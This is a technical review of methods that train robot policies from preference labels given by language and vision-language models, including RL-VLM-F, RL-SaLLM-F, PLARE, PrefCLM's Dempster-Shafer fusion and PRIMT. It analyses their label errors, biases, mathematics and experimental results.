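Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. One was balancing a pole on a cart. In three others, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a football into a goal, or sweep a cube into a hole. The other three were folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They used Google's Gemini Pro as the VLM for every task except cloth folding, where it performed poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead.

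The comparison methods also used only images and a description of the goal. In VLM Score, the same VLM rated each image from 0 to 1. In two others, the reward was the similarity between the image and the goal description, measured by CLIP in one and BLIP-2 in the other. RoboCLIP did the same with a video of the whole attempt, and Wang and colleagues ran it only on the three arm tasks.

Averaged over five runs, RL-VLM-F beat all of these methods on every task. CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only the pole-balancing task. RL-VLM-F also matched or beat agents trained on perfect labels on every task except cloth folding. It beat them on the sweeping task, probably because the benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't needed to sweep it into a hole. A label that disagrees with a benchmark's reward can therefore still be correct for the task's goal.

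To measure label accuracy, Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true task progress. As the difference grew, the VLM generally gave more correct answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer undecided ones. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall. The learned rewards were still noisy. During a perfect attempt at the sweeping task, the reward did not peak when the cube was closest to the hole.

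The setup also made the arm tasks easier to label. Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images, started its gripper close to the object, and moved the camera to show the object clearly. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the drawer task with the arm visible and random starting positions, and RL-VLM-F almost completely failed. The arm found the handle but didn't pull it. But Tu and colleagues also allowed at most 2,000 queries, compared with up to 20,000 in the original, so the failure can't be attributed to the images alone.

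Later researchers trained models specifically to compare robot behaviour. *VLP* (2025) learns preferences from pairs of robot-arm videos with written instructions. *Robometer* (2026) reports average accuracy 27.0% higher than RL-VLM-F's prompting method on pairs of attempts that differ in quality, and 32.4% higher on pairs from different tasks.

### Why comparisons worked better than scores

VLM Score and RL-VLM-F used the same VLM, the same number of queries and the same kind of reward network, so their results differ because they prompted the VLM for different judgments and trained on its answers differently. On the drawer task, most of the scores were probably 0, because an untrained arm rarely opens the drawer. A network trained to predict those scores can keep its error low by always predicting 0. The learned reward stayed at 0 even throughout an attempt that opened the drawer fully.

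Suppose a robot arm is opening a drawer, and one image shows the drawer open by 1 cm while another shows it open by 4 cm. Both images might score 0 because the drawer isn't properly open in either, but a comparison can still show that 4 cm is better. A series of such comparisons gives the arm a reward for each small improvement.

Comparisons also avoid the need for a consistent scale. A VLM that scores images in separate prompts might give two similar images 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward model would be trained on that difference as if it were real. When both images are in one prompt, the VLM only has to rank them, and the size of the gap is estimated by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to many such answers.

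Scores aren't always worse than comparisons, though. Lee and colleagues also had a small PaLM 2 model rate each summary from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, so a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8 gave a score of 7.4. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a system trained on the same model's comparisons.

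Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring worked better because it didn't need a separate reward model, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. The labeller may also have mattered, because this small model's comparisons depended heavily on which summary came first, a problem that doesn't arise when it rates one summary at a time. VLM-AR3L, from 2026, combines scores with comparisons.

### RL-SaLLM-F: reading and writing trajectories as numbers

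A single image doesn't show whether a robot's hand is moving towards a button or away from it. Tu and colleagues' method, RL-SaLLM-F, instead represents ten-step trajectory segments as text, listing the coordinates of the hand, the object and the target. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compares the segments.

When Tu and colleagues simply replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini on a button-pressing task, only 58.2% of the labels were correct, and the arm didn't learn the task. Early in training, both segments being compared usually show an arm moving aimlessly, so it isn't clear which is better. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity.

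RL-SaLLM-F first queried the language model twice about each pair, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. Label accuracy rose to 64.8%, but the arm still failed. RL-SaLLM-F then also had the language model write a better trajectory from the same starting point as the segment it preferred. If the new trajectory had the right length and format, RL-SaLLM-F added it to the training data as preferred to the real segment, without a further check that it was better. With both changes, label accuracy reached 72.3%. The language model was the same throughout, but the arm's attempts became more varied and easier to tell apart as it improved.

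On eight robot-arm tasks, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE with perfect labels, and sometimes better, although it learned more slowly on some. The queries for one training run cost about $2.19. Tu and colleagues contrast this with the higher cost of PrefCLM, a 2024 method that merges the answers of several language models using belief functions.

The invented trajectories don't have to be physically possible. RL-SaLLM-F assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, so a trajectory in which the hand jumps to the button can still train the reward model to rate being at the button highly. This assumption fails if the quality of an attempt depends on the movement itself, as it does when carrying a glass of water smoothly enough not to spill it.

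The label is also wrong whenever the language model misinterprets the task or writes a distorted trajectory, and RL-SaLLM-F has no check for this. When Tu and colleagues trained only on invented trajectories, the arm improved quickly at first but often became unstable later. In one test, the reward had an unexpected peak, which they thought might come from distorted trajectories. Wrong labels probably become more likely as the arm improves, because a real attempt may already be as good as anything the language model can write, but RL-SaLLM-F always labels the invented trajectory as better.

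### PLARE: training the policy without a reward model

In most of these methods, wrong labels distort the reward model, which distorts the estimated value of each action, which in turn distorts the robot's policy. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents PLARE, which skips the reward model and the value estimates and trains the policy directly on the labels.

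A VLM compares two segments from a fixed set of recorded attempts, using the first, middle and last image of each. The policy $\pi$ gives each recorded action a probability, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities takes the place of the summed reward:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^2)}}.$$

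Here $\sigma^1$ is the segment the VLM preferred, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants chosen by the designer. Training increases $P$, which makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the other.

Luu and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each of four simulated arm tasks. PLARE succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on average, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same labels. However, Wang and colleagues designed RL-VLM-F for agents that keep collecting new experience, and it may have needed more tuning to work well on a fixed dataset.

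| Task | Correct AI labels | Undecided pairs | Success with AI labels | Success with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70.0% | 3.0% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69.4% | 11.4% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate | 80.7% | 35.5% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a door | 70.0% | 10.3% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

The labels for the drawer, puck and door tasks were about equally accurate, but the wrong ones lowered success by 2 percentage points on the drawer task and by 14 to 19 on the other two. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much wrong labels reduce success. Discarding undecided pairs raised average success on all four tasks by 1 to 5 points.

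Luu and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm with two tasks, lifting a banana from a plate and opening a drawer. They recorded 100 human-controlled attempts, about 60% of them successful, and collected 1,000 VLM comparisons. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks. RL-VLM-F also learned both tasks, while the CLIP reward failed completely. Each method had only ten trials, so a small difference between PLARE and RL-VLM-F could be due to chance.

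### Where the labels go wrong

**Order of presentation.** Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models each pair of summaries in both orders. They counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which meant it had switched to the other summary.

| Model | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen both times | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
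| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

Averaging the two answers cancels a constant preference for one position. If a model always gives the first summary a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.5, a tie. RL-SaLLM-F discards such pairs instead, which Tu and colleagues found worked better than training on them as ties. The check removed 34% to 38% of pairs on the four tasks where they measured it.

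Checking labels by reversing the order doesn't catch a mistake the model makes both times. On a door-opening task, labels were 60% accurate without the check. If errors in the two orders were independent, the check would have discarded 48% of pairs and left labels that were 69% accurate. It actually discarded 38% and left labels that were 65% accurate. These figures come from separate training runs, but they suggest the model often repeated its mistakes.

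In *VARP* (2025), a VLM that compared only the final images of two attempts was right 68% of the time when the end states were nearly the same. *PRIMT* (2025), which combines the answers of language models and VLMs using weighted logical rules, similarly found that VLM labels became more accurate as the visual difference grew, based on 200 pairs from a button-pressing task. In the same pairs, language-model labels became more accurate as the difference in movement over time grew.

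A final image doesn't show how the robot moved, so two attempts can look the same even if one was smooth and the other hit the table. When *VARP* added a sketch of the robot's path to the final image, accuracy on attempts with nearly identical end states rose from 68% to 84%, which halved the error rate. PLARE uses three images per segment, which takes less work and captures some of the motion but can still miss a brief collision.

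The criteria for choosing between two images can conflict. One image may show the robot holding the object far from the goal, while another shows the object closer to the goal but out of the robot's grip. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the right label depends on whether grip or distance to the goal matters more. A more capable model can't settle this if the task description doesn't specify which matters more.

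Models sometimes describe events that didn't happen. Luu and colleagues list this as a source of wrong labels, and Tu and colleagues report many such labels early in training, but neither group measured how often it occurs. In one of Tu and colleagues' published examples, GPT-4o-mini preferred the second of two failed attempts to press a button, partly because it judged the hand "more closely aligned with the target position". According to the coordinates, the hand stayed farther from the button in the second attempt (0.49 to 0.51 units) than in the first (0.36 to 0.39 units).

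The choice is defensible, because the second hand was moving slightly closer and the first slightly further away. But the stated reason is false, and the pair still passed the order check. RL-VLM-F is also vulnerable to this kind of error, because its second prompt contains only the VLM's written description, so the labelling step can't correct mistakes in that description.

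## 2024: fusing a crowd of language models with belief functions

RL-VLM-F, RL-SaLLM-F and PLARE each take their labels from one model. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which dates from July 2024, uses a crowd of language models instead. Each model writes a program that scores a robot's behaviour, and the programs' scores for two segments of behaviour together decide the preference label. PrefCLM combines the scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory for combining uncertain evidence. This takes account of how far apart each program's two scores are, whereas a majority vote would count only which segment each program scores higher.

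### Belief that stays undecided

Suppose one labeller has studied two clips closely and thinks each is equally likely to be better, while another had a blocked camera and saw nothing. Ordinary probabilities would be 50/50 for both labellers. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes them by spreading a total belief of 1, known as mass, over sets of answers. For a pair of clips, mass can go to "first", to "second", or to "either" when the evidence doesn't support assigning it to one clip. The first labeller has masses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second has 0, 0 and 1.

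The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that hardly anyone else took up the theory until 1981, when three papers at an AI conference recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty.

The masses are easiest to interpret when a labeller's answer is either certain to be correct or completely uninformative. Suppose a labeller has a 70% chance of a clear view, which guarantees a correct answer, and that its answer is otherwise uninformative. If it answers "first", a mass of 0.7 goes to "first" and 0.3 to "either". No mass goes to "second", because an uninformative answer is not evidence against the first clip. The probability that the first clip is better then lies between 0.7 (its belief) and 1 (its plausibility).

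A second labeller might have a 60% chance of a clear view, independent of whether the first has one. If both answer "first", their answers leave the question undecided only if neither had a clear view, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The mass on "first" therefore rises to 0.88.

If the second labeller answers "second" instead, there are four cases: only the first labeller had a clear view (probability 0.28), only the second did (0.18), neither did (0.12), or both did (0.42). The last case is impossible, because two labellers with clear views would have agreed. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.58, which gives 0.48 to "first", 0.31 to "second" and 0.21 to "either".

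In general, the rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to the answers that both sets have in common:

$$m(X) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A\cap B = X} m_1(A)\,m_2(B), \qquad K = \sum_{A\cap B=\varnothing} m_1(A)\,m_2(B).$$

"First" and "either" have "first" in common, so their product counts towards "first". "First" and "second" have nothing in common, so their product goes into $K$, the conflict. A third source combines with the result in the same way, and the order doesn't matter.

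### From ten programs to one label

The standard version of PrefCLM makes ten separate calls to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The programs GPT-4o writes are called scorers below, to distinguish them from the learning robot.

1. Each call receives a short task description and an outline in Python code of the robot, the objects and the recorded data. The model writes a scorer that gives a whole 25-step segment one number. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and repairs it.
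2. When the training loop needs a label, every scorer rates both segments. PrefCLM divides each rating by the sum of the two, so ratings of 8 and 2 become shares of 0.8 and 0.2.
3. The shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ become masses:

$$m(\text{either}) = 0.3\,\big(1-|s_1-s_2|\big), \quad m(\text{first}) = s_1\big(1-m(\text{either})\big), \quad m(\text{second}) = s_2\big(1-m(\text{either})\big).$$

4. Dempster's rule combines the masses of all the scorers, and the answer with the largest total becomes the label. A win for "either" gives a label of 0.5.

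The constant 0.3 is the maximum indecision a scorer can have. Indecision reaches that maximum when the scorer's two ratings are equal, and falls to zero as either rating's share approaches 1.

Ten short programs label every pair in the training run, and the language models never see the pairs. The higher cost that Tu and colleagues attribute to PrefCLM therefore can't come from labelling more pairs. Each program applies the same criteria throughout, so a mistake in its code affects every similar pair in the same way.

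The scorers differ even when the same model writes all of them. For a simulated two-legged walker, the benchmark's own reward depends only on how upright, tall and fast the robot is at each moment. One published scorer adds terms for energy use and steady height over the whole segment, while another subtracts 100 points for a fall. Criteria such as steadiness depend on several moments together, so a reward for a single step can't fully capture them. PrefCLM still trains an ordinary reward model on the labels, so the model can only approximate these criteria by summing rewards for individual steps.

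An optional filter removes poor scorers before training. A human expert compares 15 pairs of segments from PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. PrefCLM then calculates the cosine similarity between the expert's list of answers and each scorer's, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. It keeps scorers with a similarity above 0.5 on walking and running tasks and above 0.6 on robot-arm tasks.

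How strict this is depends on how the lists represent the answers. If "first" is −1 and "second" is 1, a scorer must agree with the expert on at least 12 of the 15 pairs to pass the lower threshold and 13 to pass the higher one. PrefCLM's definitions use 0 and 1 instead, so agreement on "first" adds nothing to the similarity. If the expert chose "second" on eight pairs, even a scorer that always chose "second" would get a similarity of 0.73 and pass both thresholds.

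### One confident scorer against two doubtful ones

Suppose scorer 1 gives the two segments shares of 0.8 and 0.2, while scorers 2 and 3 both give them 0.4 and 0.6. The majority favours the second segment. Scorer 1 has masses of 0.704 on "first", 0.176 on "second" and 0.12 on "either". The other two each have 0.304, 0.456 and 0.24. The table shows the products for scorers 1 and 2.

| | Scorer 2: first (0.304) | Scorer 2: second (0.456) | Scorer 2: either (0.24) |
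|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer 1: first (0.704)** | 0.214, first | 0.321, conflict | 0.169, first |
| **Scorer 1: second (0.176)** | 0.054, conflict | 0.080, second | 0.042, second |
| **Scorer 1: either (0.12)** | 0.036, first | 0.055, second | 0.029, either |

The conflict is 0.375. Dividing the other totals by 0.625 gives 0.67 to "first", 0.28 to "second" and 0.05 to "either". Combining these masses with scorer 3's gives 0.62, 0.36 and 0.02, so PrefCLM labels the first segment as better, against the majority.

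Setting the cap on indecision to zero hardly changes this result. The rule then multiplies the shares, and "first" gets 0.64 instead of 0.62. With the cap at 0.3, "either" cannot win. Even a single scorer with equal ratings has masses of 0.35 for "first", 0.35 for "second" and 0.3 for "either", and the share for "either" shrinks with each added scorer. The cap would have to be above 0.87 for ten such scorers to produce an undecided label. PrefCLM therefore almost always labels a pair "first" or "second", even the ambiguous early pairs that RL-SaLLM-F is designed to discard.

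If an undecided label did occur, it would also have the wrong effect, because a label of 0.5 marks a tie, while mass on "either" represents missing evidence.

### Score gaps as a substitute for accuracy

With only two possible answers, PrefCLM's procedure is equivalent to a weighted vote. If we add the mass on "either" to the mass on each segment, Dempster's rule multiplies these sums across scorers, apart from a common factor. Each scorer's vote therefore has a weight of

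$$\ln\frac{m(\text{first})+m(\text{either})}{m(\text{second})+m(\text{either})},$$

and the first segment wins when the weights add up to more than zero. In the example, scorer 1 has a weight of 1.02 and each of the others has −0.25, so it would take five such scorers to overrule it.

This resembles the log-odds vote described earlier, in which a labeller with accuracy $p$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. But PrefCLM's weights come from the ratings, and nobody has checked how often a scorer with a given gap is right. The table shows the accuracy that would justify each weight.

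| Shares of the two ratings | Mass on "either" | Weight of the vote | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 74% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.49 | 92% |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice in the code. Ratings of 2 and 1 give shares of 0.67 and 0.33. If the programmer adds 10 points to every rating, the same segments get 12 and 11, with shares of 0.52 and 0.48. The scorer ranks the segments as before, but its vote now has about a ninth of the weight.

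Negative ratings cause a worse problem. If the scorer with the fall penalty gives an upright walker 2 points and a fallen one −98, the sum is −96. The upright walker's share is then −0.02 and the fallen walker's is 1.02, so the formula ranks the fallen walker higher. When both walkers fall, as they often do early in training, both ratings are negative and the worse attempt gets the larger share. Subtracting each scorer's lowest possible rating first would avoid the reversal, but the published formula doesn't do this.

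Dempster-Shafer theory can account for differences in accuracy. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) says that its combination rule is meant for equally reliable sources and that other sources need discounting first. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) describes discounting as multiplying all of a source's masses by its reliability and moving the remainder to "either". If scorer 1 had a reliability of 0.5, its masses would become 0.352, 0.088 and 0.56, and its weight would fall from 1.02 to 0.34. The other two scorers would then outweigh it.

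PrefCLM uses the 15 expert comparisons only to accept or reject scorers, though it could also use them to estimate each scorer's reliability. Those estimates would be imprecise, because a scorer that gets 12 of the 15 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 52% to 96%.

### Ten copies of the same opinion

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose ten scorers are identical, and each gives the two segments shares of 0.55 and 0.45. One scorer alone has a mass of 0.40 on "first", ten together have 0.76, and twenty would have 0.91, even though the copies add no new evidence. PrefCLM keeps only the winning answer, so the inflated mass doesn't matter when all the scorers agree. But when they disagree, nine copies of this scorer can overrule an independent one that gives the first segment 0.2 and the second 0.8.

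The ten GPT-4o scorers aren't exact copies, but they are all calls to one model, so they share its training and its criteria for good walking. Dempster ruled out such cases. Denœux quotes his remark that "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" don't count as independent sources.

Critics objected that the theory offers no test for independence, whereas ordinary probability defines it. Shafer replies that Bayesians must also judge whether new information is independent of the other uncertainties. He also showed by example how to re-sort dependent evidence into independent pieces. For PrefCLM, this would mean counting the scorers' shared assumptions once and adding only what each scorer contributes separately, but nobody knows how to divide a language model's code this way.

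Denœux's cautious rule doesn't require that division. It breaks each source's masses into separate amounts of support for each answer, and keeps only the strongest support for each answer instead of combining the support from all the sources. Ten copies of the doubtful scorer therefore produce the same masses as one. However, the rule also ignores agreement between independent sources. In the earlier example, scorer 1 would outweigh any number of independent scorers with shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Denœux designed the rule for reliable sources with overlapping evidence, and nobody has established that a language model's scorers are reliable in this sense.

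### Zadeh's objection

The best-known criticism of Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, and concerns sources that strongly disagree. R Project's *Zadeh Example* gives a numerical case. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule gives it a belief of 100%. The conflict $K$ is 0.9999, so this certainty rests on one ten-thousandth of the original mass. The tumour would still get 100% if both doctors had given it 0.1% or 30%.

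In 2005 Rolf Haenni blamed the way the example represents the doctors' opinions. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are right to rule out the other's diagnosis, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. *Zadeh Example* follows this reasoning and builds a different model, in which the patient has a disease that at least one doctor named. It puts 98% of the mass on "meningitis or concussion" and gives a tumour a plausibility of 2%.

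*DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem rather than the original one. Users could also distrust the result when the conflict is high, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* points out that no theory specifies in advance how much conflict is too much.

Other rules keep the conflicting mass instead of removing it. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on a version of the doctors' example with 90% and 10% in place of 99% and 1%. Ronald Yager's rule leaves 0.99 of the mass undecided among all three diagnoses. A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade puts 0.81 on the pair of favoured diagnoses, without choosing between them, and 0.01 on the diagnosis that both doctors thought unlikely.

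Discounting keeps Dempster's rule and makes only a small change to its inputs. If we allow a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable, the belief in a tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. This large effect from a small change supports Haenni's diagnosis that the zeros cause the problem, so anyone using the rule has to keep unjustified zeros out of the inputs.

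PrefCLM compares only two segments, so an unpopular third answer can't win, but its formula can give a segment a share of zero. If a scorer that gives points only for touching the button rates one segment 0 and the other 0.01, the shares are 0 and 1, with no indecision. That scorer then determines the label regardless of the other nine. If two such scorers favor opposite segments, the conflict is 1 and the rule divides by zero. Several published scorers also return 0 when a segment's first action is missing, which has nothing to do with how well the robot moved. Moving 5% of every scorer's mass to "either" would stop one scorer from overriding the rest and avoid the division by zero, because it limits each vote's weight to $\ln 20 = 3.0$.

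Zadeh also questioned whether some sources can be combined at all. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a 1980s paper that went online in 2013, proposes a test that treats each source as giving one entry to every individual in a population. The source's mass on an entry is the share of individuals who have it. The sources can be combined only if the entries can be paired so that no individual has two contradictory ones.

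Scorers 1 and 2 fail this test. Scorer 1's entry is "first" for 70.4% of individuals, but scorer 2 has a compatible entry, "first" or "either", for only 54.4%, so at least 16% must have contradictory entries. Most scorers that clearly disagree would fail in the same way, so the test would prevent fusion where PrefCLM needs it. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), a reply from the same period, uses a different population model in which Zadeh's restriction doesn't limit Dempster's rule.

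### Six simulated tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested PrefCLM with the PEBBLE training loop on six tasks. In three, a simulated two-legged walker, cheetah or four-legged robot had to walk or run. In the other three, a robot arm had to press a button, unlock a door or open a drawer. Training used between 600 labels for the two-legged walker and 5,000 for the drawer, and each result is an average over five runs.

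On most tasks, PrefCLM did about as well as scripted teachers. It beat them on the button and door tasks, but not on walking and running. The scripted teachers had an advantage in walking and running because the reward they used for labelling was also the measure of success. The arm tasks are a fairer comparison because success there meant completing the task. Filtering the scorers with the 15 expert comparisons helped most on the four-legged walker and drawer tasks, which the unfiltered version hadn't fully learned.

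The cheetah trained with PrefCLM ran on two legs, while the one trained by a scripted teacher hopped on its back leg. Wang, Zhao and colleagues consider the two-legged gait more natural and attribute it to the scorers' wider criteria. They show pictures as evidence but don't measure how natural either gait was.

They also compared PrefCLM with PrefEVO, a single-model method that they adapted from Eureka, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a reward function and keeps the best version. PrefEVO ran for five rounds of 16 candidate programs and chose among them by their similarity to the same 15 expert answers. It also gave the model information about the robot's performance to guide its revisions. PrefEVO did no better than PrefCLM without the filter.

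Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a robot's performance is a poor guide to the quality of the labels, because a reward model comes between the two. Choosing one winner from so many candidates may also have contributed. A program that is right on 70% of pairs has about a 0.5% chance of matching all 15 answers, but the chance that at least one of 80 such programs does so is roughly one in three. The comparison therefore favours a crowd over this particular search, and doesn't separate the benefit of having several scorers from that of belief functions.

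### Voting against fusion

To isolate the effect of fusion, Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a majority vote and repeated the walker and button tasks. These runs used no expert answers. The table gives performance at the end of training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Crowd | Button success, fusion | Button success, vote | Walker return, fusion | Walker return, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
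| 3 GPT-4 scorers | 37% ± 13 | 31% ± 8 | 719 ± 42 | 598 ± 71 |
| 10 GPT-4 scorers | 75% ± 9 | 58% ± 2 | 847 ± 11 | 760 ± 37 |
| 20 GPT-4 scorers | 64% ± 0.3 | 50% ± 4 | 845 ± 111 | 816 ± 14 |
| GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B | 41% ± 2 | 38% ± 9 | 642 ± 57 | 569 ± 19 |

With five runs per method, two averages have to differ by about one and a half standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The two gaps at ten scorers are large enough, but those for the button with three scorers, the button with the mixed crowd, and the walker with 20 scorers are too small. Fusion was also ahead in all eight comparisons, which would be surprising if it made no difference.

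Fusion can only improve on voting if scorers tend to be right when their ratings are far apart. These results suggest that scorers do, even though nobody has calibrated the ratings. That is plausible for a button, since almost any sensible program gives a much higher rating to an attempt that presses it. Part of fusion's advantage may simply come from breaking ties. Crowds of 10 and 20 can tie in a majority vote, and if each scorer were independently right 70% of the time, ten of them would tie on about 10% of pairs.

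A single GPT-4 scorer reached a 38% success rate on the button and a return of 479 on the walker. Three scorers greatly improved the walker but not the button's final success rate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe performance as nearly unchanged from 10 to 20 scorers. That is true of the walker's final return, but the button's success rate fell from 75% to 64%. With voting, it fell from 58% to 50%. Adding independent scorers should keep improving the labels, so the lack of progress is what we would expect if additional scorers repeat the mistakes of earlier ones. But the labels may already have been good enough, and something else may have limited the robot. No measurement of label accuracy is available to decide between these explanations.

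The large gain from the first few scorers seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that averaging several answers from one model lowered its agreement with people. The difference may be that PrefCLM's scorers are separate programs. The others can correct for a badly chosen threshold or weight in one program, but not for a misconception that GPT-4 writes into all of them.

Mixing models from three companies, which might have reduced such shared mistakes, didn't clearly help. Compared with three GPT-4 scorers, the mixed crowd did slightly better on the button task and worse on the walker task. The experiment changed the models' quality as well as their diversity, so these results don't isolate the effect of diversity.

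A second experiment on the walker varied quality directly, by replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5.

| Scorers | Final walker return |
|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4 | 719 ± 42 |
| 2 GPT-4 and 1 GPT-3.5 | 715 ± 48 |
| 1 GPT-4 and 2 GPT-3.5 | 626 ± 30 |
| 3 GPT-3.5 | 582 ± 98 |
| 1 GPT-3.5 | 322 ± 56 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues credit belief functions with limiting the damage from weaker models. The experiment doesn't test this because it has no majority-vote runs, where two good scorers could also outvote a poor one. PrefCLM has no information about which model is weaker, so it gives GPT-3.5 less influence only if GPT-3.5's programs happen to produce smaller gaps.

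Better labels didn't guarantee stable behaviour either. With 20 scorers, the arm's success rate on the button task peaked at 99% but ended at 64%. With ten scorers on the drawer task, it peaked at 87% and ended at 40%. The peak of a noisy curve always overstates performance, but these falls are large. Replacing PEBBLE with two newer training methods, SURF and MRN, raised the final success rate on the drawer task to 50% and 60%, with both peaks still close to 87%. The training method therefore accounts for some of the fall.

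### A robot that feeds people

The final experiment tested whether a crowd of language models could adapt a robot to one person's wishes. A real robot arm, which had already learned the basic movement in simulation, brought a spoon to the mouths of ten students and staff with an average age of 24.5. Each participant described in words how they wanted the arm to move, and ten language models turned the description into scorers, which PrefCLM filtered with expert comparisons.

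After the robot had trained in simulation for about two more hours, the participant tried it and commented on it, for instance that it approached too directly. Each model then revised its scorer, and PrefCLM relabelled the stored segments and retrained the reward model. The participant commented three times in total. PrefEVO went through the same process with a single model.

Participants then tried the original robot and the two adapted ones three times each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and also rated how well the two adapted versions suited them personally. PrefCLM scored significantly higher than PrefEVO on both questions ($p < 0.01$).

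Ten people are enough to detect a large and consistent preference. If people had no real preference, all ten would favor the same robot only 0.2% of the time, but a split of eight to two or more uneven would occur 11% of the time. Even a unanimous result would be compatible with about 30% of the wider population disagreeing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a test designed for two separate groups, although the same people rated both robots, and repeated ratings from one person aren't independent evidence. The participants were also young adults from one university, so their ratings may not carry over to people who need help with eating. The study had no majority-vote version, so the higher ratings may come from having ten scorers interpret each comment rather than from the rule used to combine their scores.

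## 2025: fusing language and vision models with weighted logical rules

Every scorer in PrefCLM reads the same numerical record of the robot's movements, and every query in RL-VLM-F shows the model images. Adding votes to either method can't recover information missing from its type of input. *PRIMT*, which the group behind PrefCLM released in September 2025, therefore combines a text judge, which reads numbers, with an image judge, which looks at images. Both judges are GPT-4o, so they differ in their input but not in their training.

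Giving the two judges different inputs removes one cause of shared mistakes, because a hidden latch doesn't affect a judge that reads the door's angle from the data. Both judges can still be wrong in the same way about what makes a good attempt.

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two judges. If each is independently right on 75% of pairs, both are right on 56%, both are wrong on 6%, and they disagree on the other 38%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss gives 75% accuracy, no better than one judge, while always following the right judge would give 94%. The benefit of the second judge therefore depends on how well the method chooses between them. PRIMT makes this choice using probabilistic soft logic, a system of weighted rules in which statements can be partly true.

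### What each judge misses

Wang, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the judges' weaknesses with four pairs of attempts at a simulated door-opening task. Attempt A is better in each pair.

| What happened | Image judge | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attempt opens the door, but A heads steadily for the handle | Undecided | Prefers A |
| Both open the door, but B hesitates and drifts backwards | Misses the difference | Prefers A |
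| A grips the handle, while B touches the hinge side of the door | Prefers A | Rates them equal |
| Only A opens the door | Prefers A | Rates them equal, believing both succeeded |

The image judge receives only a few still frames, so it can miss a short pause or the direction of a movement. The text judge receives the whole sequence of coordinates, but must infer from them whether the gripper is holding the right part of the door. It misjudged the last pair because the coordinates of the failed attempt resembled those of a success.

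Four chosen examples don't establish how common these errors are. The test on 200 pairs from a button-pressing task, mentioned earlier, gives broader evidence. It uses one measure of difference for each judge. For the visual difference, the image model CLIP turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how far one clip's set of frames is from the other's. For the temporal difference, a program compares how jerky the two movements are. If $x_t$ is the robot's state and action at step $t$, the jerkiness of a clip with $T$ steps is

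$$v = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \lVert x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1} \rVert.$$

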